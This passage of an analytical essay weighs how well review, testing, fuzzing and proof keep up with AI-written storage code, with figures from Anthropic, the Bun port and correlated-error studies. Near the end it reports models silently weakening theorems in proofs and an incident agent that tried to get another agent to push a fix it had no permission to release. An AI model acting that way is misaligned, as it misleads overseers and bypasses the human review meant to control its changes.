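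Using different agents didn't reliably produce versions that failed on different inputs. In 87 of 158 pairs of faulty versions from different agents, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. Majority voting still reduced the mean number of failures from 387 to 131 across all possible groups of three versions. But more than half of the original mean came from a single version with 10,469 failures, which the other two versions in a group could outvote. The worst groups still failed on 419 tests, because two versions with the same fault outvote a correct third.

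Both experiments used one small program, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs. They rejected the assumption that versions fail independently, but did not conclude that multiple versions are useless.

Two implementations by the same model are even less independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. When three versions came from one model, voting among them achieved only 27% of the improvement that independent failures would give, compared with 44% when they came from at least two models. Varying the prompts barely helped. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, which is discouraging for storage, where many faults occur in rare conditions.

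Better models may still make the same mistakes as each other. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. These were not coding tasks, and the models are now old, but the result is a reason to measure whether models' errors are independent instead of assuming they are.

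If two storage programs each corrupt one write in a million and their failures are independent, both will corrupt the same write once in a trillion. If half of one program's failures also occur in the other, both will fail together once in two million writes, and comparing them will miss half of the first program's failures. An established, human-written file system is probably a better comparison than another program by the model that wrote the first. However, the model may have learned from that file system's public source code and reproduced one of its faults.

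## How the cost of each method grows with the volume of code

Backups and staged releases limit the damage from each fault that gets past a team's checks, but they don't reduce the number of faults. If the team releases ten times as much code of the same quality, it has ten times as many faults to catch. Its checks then have more code to cover, and they must also miss a smaller share of the faults to keep the number that reach users from rising.

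### How much code models write

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which sells the Claude models and so benefits from reporting large gains. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. By September the share was over 90%. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, compared with 8 times in the second quarter. The later figures come from Anthropic's stock-market filing, as reported in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

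The number of separate changes also grew. Anthropic (2026) gives an average of about 2,500 merged changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September. The September figure may be closer to a peak, since the chart of daily merges described in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) reaches about 17,000 in early September and 30,401 on its highest day. Even 17,000 a day is close to the 18,533 changes that developers gathered over about two months for all of Linux 7.3.

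Line counts exaggerate useful output. Anthropic thinks the 8-fold figure overstates the productivity gain. In 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* pointed out that models make it easy to produce a lot of low-value code, and guessed that engineers were less than twice as productive. Low-value code still needs checking, because a rarely used clean-up script with permission to delete files can destroy as much data as the main program.

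### Reading the Bun port

None of those figures covers storage code or describes an individual project. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one large project in detail. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026, Sumner, who created Bun, used up to 64 copies of Claude at a time to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. The work took 11 days from start to merge, and the merged change added 1,009,272 lines.

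At Kemerer and Paulk's rate of 200 lines an hour, the port would take this long to read:

| Code | Lines | Reading time | Working years of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zig code | 535,496 | 2,677 hours | 1.3 |
| Lines added by the port | 1,009,272 | 5,046 hours | 2.5 |

A team would need about 57 people to read the added lines in 11 eight-hour days. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and it would have taken 390 people to read the code at that pace. These estimates may be too high for a port, because a reader can compare much of the new code with the old line by line, and too low for unfamiliar storage code.

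The gap between reading time and writing time is also wide for small systems. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* (Suiche, 2026) describes a kernel of about 5,100 lines. Reading it would take 25 hours, 40 times as long as the model spent writing it. The kernel started up and passed its own tests, but it couldn't yet run any outside programs. Another model took eight days and about 1,290 edits to get it to run a few.

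Sumner read much of the Bun port beside the original, but not all of it. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the diff and were told to assume that the code was wrong. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching real discrepancies. Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks, also had to pass on all six platforms.

By 8 July, less than two months after the merge, users and developers had found 19 regressions, or about one for every 53,000 added lines. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one. This is a good result, but the port had two advantages that a new file system would lack: a large existing test suite and a working original to compare with. Two months is also a short time in which to discover silent faults.

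### Costs that grow with lines and costs that grow with changes

The hours people spend on a full review grow in proportion to the number of lines of code. Clinton reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that once most of the company's developers were running several agents at a time, they could work only as fast as people could review the code. Anthropic now leaves much of the review to models and reserves human review for regulated or critical code.

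Model review moves most of this cost to machines. The Bun port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or 16 cents per added line, for the writing, two reviews and the repairs. If a person earns $100 an hour and reads 200 lines an hour, reading alone costs 50 cents a line. Clinton expects the total cost of automated review to keep rising with the amount of code, even as the price of each review falls.

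The cost of testing depends mainly on how many versions a team tests. In *The Test Suite Was the Incident*, Meiklejohn (2026) measured the cost for a web application. In one night, 168 test runs used 195 machine-hours and cost almost $200, or about 70 minutes of machine time and a little over a dollar per run. Forty-nine of the runs failed. Meiklejohn blames fragile, unmaintained test data and considers none of the changes especially risky.

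The computing power needed for crash tests depends heavily on which workloads are run. Suppose a project merges 30,000 changes a day, all of which could affect its file system. ACE's 300 smallest workloads take 35 minutes on one processor core, so running them on every change would keep about 730 cores busy. The two-operation workloads take 2,800 machine-hours and cost $64 per version at 2018 prices, so running them on every change would need 3.5 million machines and cost $1.9 million a day.

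Running the larger set once a night costs only $64, but then a failure could come from any of the day's 30,000 changes. If the failure repeats reliably and has a single cause, a developer can find the faulty change by testing the version midway through the day's changes and repeatedly halving the range that could contain it. This takes about 15 runs of the failing workload. With nightly testing, a faulty change may also be in use for a day before anyone knows about it.

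Teams can also save machine time by running only the tests that a change could affect. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the number of automated build and test jobs grew 25-fold in six months. The company patched its test-selection service three times before it found a lasting solution. In storage code, a selection rule that is too narrow could be dangerous. It might treat a change to a memory cache as unrelated to the file system and skip the crash tests that would have caught a missing flush.

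Frequent changes weaken the evidence from fuzzing too. At 30,000 changes a day, a new version appears every 2.9 seconds. A thousand copies of Hydra could complete about 300,000 runs in that time, which would show only that fewer than about 1 run in 100,000 fails. If the team freezes one version for eight hours, the same machines can lower this bound to 1 in a billion. A team that wants strong evidence from fuzzing therefore has to release less often than it merges.

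Proof repair has a similar limit. The median repair in the xv6 project took 35 minutes of agent time, so agents that repair the proof after each change, one at a time, can handle about 41 changes a day. They can handle more if several changes share one repair or affect separate modules.

The table lists the costs of each method. "Measured" means that somebody recorded the figure on a real project, often only one.

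| Method | Human time | Machine cost | After a later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | 5 hours per 1,000 lines (measured on small exercises) | None | Read the diff and the code it affects (not measured) |
| Model review | Judging the findings (not measured) | Less than 16 cents a line (estimated from the Bun port) | Review the diff again, at a similar cost per line (estimated) |
| Crash testing of a file system | Settling what the system promises, and investigating failures (not measured) | 35 minutes on one core for 300 workloads, or $64 for 254,000 (measured) | Run the tests again, at the same cost |
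| Fuzzing | Writing checkers and investigating failures (not measured) | About 8,000 machine-hours for 3 billion runs (estimated from a measured speed) | Start counting runs again |
| Agent-written proof | Two people for 102 days, for 6,657 lines (measured) | Under $3,000 in subscriptions, plus rented machines (measured) | A median of 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts (measured, mostly on small changes) |

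The proof figures may not grow in proportion to code size. The two xv6 researchers typed nearly one prompt for every line of the kernel. At that ratio, people would have to type about 900,000 prompts for a million-line program. Newer models may need less direction, but nobody has measured this on a large storage system.

### The expected number of escaped faults

A method can keep up with the volume of code and still let more faults through. If the checks miss faults independently of each other, the expected number of escaped faults is

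E = N × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ

where N is the number of faults introduced and each m is the share of faults that one check misses.

Suppose a model writes 100,000 lines of storage code with five faults per 1,000 lines, so N = 500. Model review misses 50% of them, testing misses 20% and proof misses 10%. These numbers are only for illustration. They give

E = 500 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 5

If the model writes a million lines of the same quality, 50 faults escape, even if every check covers every line on time. To keep the number at five, either the checks together would have to miss only 1 fault in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, or the model would have to make a tenth as many mistakes per line.

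Nobody has published a fault rate for the AI-written code at Anthropic. The company reports that many of its staff considered Claude's code worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. If the two are equally good, 45 times as much code has about 45 times as many faults.

The assumed 50% for model review is realistic but uncertain. Sashiko missed 46% of known Linux bugs, and Anthropic estimates that automated review would have missed about two thirds of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Both figures come from bugs that earlier checks had missed, so they may understate how well a model catches ordinary bugs.

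Success measures can also miss the faults that matter most for storage. Clinton cites the software company Intercom, which automatically approves 19% of its changes. Intercom doubled its number of releases while downtime from breaking changes fell by 35%. Downtime is easy to notice, so these figures are good evidence about failures that stop a service, but they provide little evidence about silent corruption.

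### When the checks miss the same faults

Multiplying the shares is only correct if a fault that escapes one check is no more likely than any other fault to escape the next. In the example, testing misses 100 of the 500 faults and proof misses 50. If review and testing also miss all 50 that proof misses, 50 faults escape instead of five. If review or testing catches each of those 50, none escape. The separate miss rates are consistent with any number from zero to 50.

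Using the same model to write the code, the simulated disk and the specification makes the checks less likely to catch its mistakes. For example, if the model writes code that retries a failed fsync as if that were safe, the simulated disk and the specification may contain the same mistake, and the faulty code would then pass every check.

Now suppose that 5% of the 500 faults come from such misunderstandings, and that all three checks miss them. Each check still has the same overall miss rate. Testing on its own, for example, would still miss 100 faults, made up of the 25 shared ones and 75 others.

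| Stage | Faults left if the checks miss independently | Faults left if 25 are misunderstandings that every check shares |
|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 500 | 500 |
| After model review | 250 | 250 |
| After testing | 50 | 61 |
| After proof | 5 | 27 |

More than five times as many faults escape, although each check looks just as good when measured alone. Adding a fourth check that misses 10% of faults would reduce the 5 escaped faults in the middle column to 0.5. But if the fourth check shares the same misunderstandings, it would reduce the 27 only to 25. Having somebody else write the specification would help more. If they noticed half the shared misunderstandings, about 14 faults would escape.

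The share of such faults in storage code is unknown. Clinton says that Anthropic's specialised review agents "do not share biases and blindspots", but gives no measurements. Separate agents can help, because a reviewer that sees only the diff, as in the Bun port, doesn't inherit the writer's mistaken reasoning. But it may still have learned the same wrong fact about fsync in training, and the coding agents in the repeat of the Knight and Leveson experiment shared many faults.

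One of the Bun regressions shows how a fault can pass two reviews. The Zig code called a function inside an assertion, a check that a condition holds, and the call ran in every version of the program. Claude translated the assertion into Rust's `debug_assert!`, which the compiler removes from release versions along with everything inside it. The two pieces of code looked alike, and the debug version worked. If a storage program called its flush function inside such an assertion, the flush would run in every debug test but not in the release version that users run.

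### Work that still needs people

A model can draft the specification, but a person has to decide what the storage system should promise, including whether losing the last second of work after a power failure is acceptable to users. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that a complete specification can be longer and harder to write than the program itself, particularly for an application with many irregular rules. Storage is often easier to specify, as ShardStore's short reference models show. Promises about crashes and errors are harder to specify, but they change less often than the code.

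People also have to judge what the tools report. At Anthropic, the share of changes that receive substantive comments from automated reviewers rose from 16% to 54% after the agents had to prove that each finding was valid. If this share applied to 30,000 changes a day, 16,200 would have such comments. Spending five minutes on each change would take 1,350 hours, the daily work of about 170 people. Agents can handle many of the comments, but then people rely on the models' judgement of their own work.

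Reading a random sample is one way to limit this work. Anthropic has people review some of the automated approvals, choosing more from the riskier code. Such a sample catches few faults, but reviewers can use it to estimate how many the automated checks miss. The precision depends on the size of the sample, not on the total number of changes, so the human hours needn't grow with the volume. If reviewers read 300 random changes and find three faults, about 1% of all changes have a fault they can recognise. The true share may be twice as high if they miss half of the faults. Sampling is a poor way to measure rare faults, because even if reviewers find none in 300 changes, the share could still be 1%, or 300 faulty changes a day out of 30,000.

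Each fault found must still be fixed. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's model Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. According to Anthropic, the main difficulty then became fixing them fast enough. Kernel bugs reported by Syzbot took a mean of 138 days to fix. If a tool reported ten real faults a day and each took that long, about 1,380 would be open at any time. In storage, each open fault may keep damaging data, and someone must still find and restore the affected files after the fault is fixed.

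Agents can shorten the wait by writing the fixes. Bun's fuzzers pass each failure to Claude, which reproduces it and proposes a fix for a person to review. Letting an agent release its own fixes would be faster still but would remove a useful safeguard. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that investigated incidents and had no permission to release code. After a model upgrade, it asked another agent to push a fix, but a required human review stopped the change.

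### Arguments for proof, testing and human understanding

Some researchers see proof as especially well suited to machine-written code, because a proof checker doesn't depend on the honesty or skill of whoever wrote the proof. A developer of the verified compiler CertiRocq makes this case from experience in the blog post *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 7,800-line proof for part of the compiler in about 96 hours, while a comparable proof had taken the developer several months by hand. The time people need to check such a result doesn't grow with the length of the proof.

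The older proof also served as a template, which a new storage system might not have. The post acknowledges that models sometimes silently weaken a theorem, and that this way of working depends on commercial models whose price and availability can change. According to Suiche, a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for all customers in June 2026, soon after its release. A team that relied on one model to repair a million lines of proof could face a serious maintenance problem if it lost access, because its engineers might be unable to update the proof themselves.

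Others think that testing gives more assurance for the same effort. *The Specification Spectrum* recommends testing general properties on thousands of random inputs, using strict types, and proving only selected parts. Results from crash testing support this view. ACE's least demanding set of workloads exposed three of the ten new bugs in mature Linux file systems. The xv6 proof took months and uncovered 13 bugs in total, although it ruled out many others that tests might never reach.

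Testing finds fewer faults for the same effort as the easy ones disappear. Bun's developers ran its parsers 100 billion times with fuzzers, which led to only about 15 fixes. The property being tested can also be too weak. The essay's example for a sorting function checks only that no element is greater than the one after it, so a function that always returns an empty list would pass. Similarly, a storage test that checks only the order of files in a directory could pass after the file system had lost all of them.

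Several Linux developers argue for a third position, that people must understand whatever they merge. Suiche expects models to rewrite much of the world's old system software, but also thinks people must remain able to repair it. When a serious flaw appears, users need someone who can explain and fix it. Sumner kept the Rust code close to the original Zig partly so Bun's team could still maintain it.

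People can no longer realistically understand every line at the volumes described here, and doing so never gave complete protection. OpenZFS's developers misunderstood their faulty check even though they could read it. People can more realistically aim to understand the design: what the system guarantees, how it arranges data on the disk, and which writes must happen before others. For a small storage engine, this may also include reading all the code that writes to the disk.

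Teams can make assurance easier by keeping the amount of new storage code small. Seven people at Anthropic used agents to build Scion, a system that stores the company's source code, along with its review tool and several related systems, and moved the company onto them in five months. Newman (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Scion* that the data stays in established database and file-storage services, and expects most custom software to follow the same pattern. Those services already handle failed disks and interrupted writes, so the new code doesn't have to, but they will still delete a file if the new code requests it by mistake.
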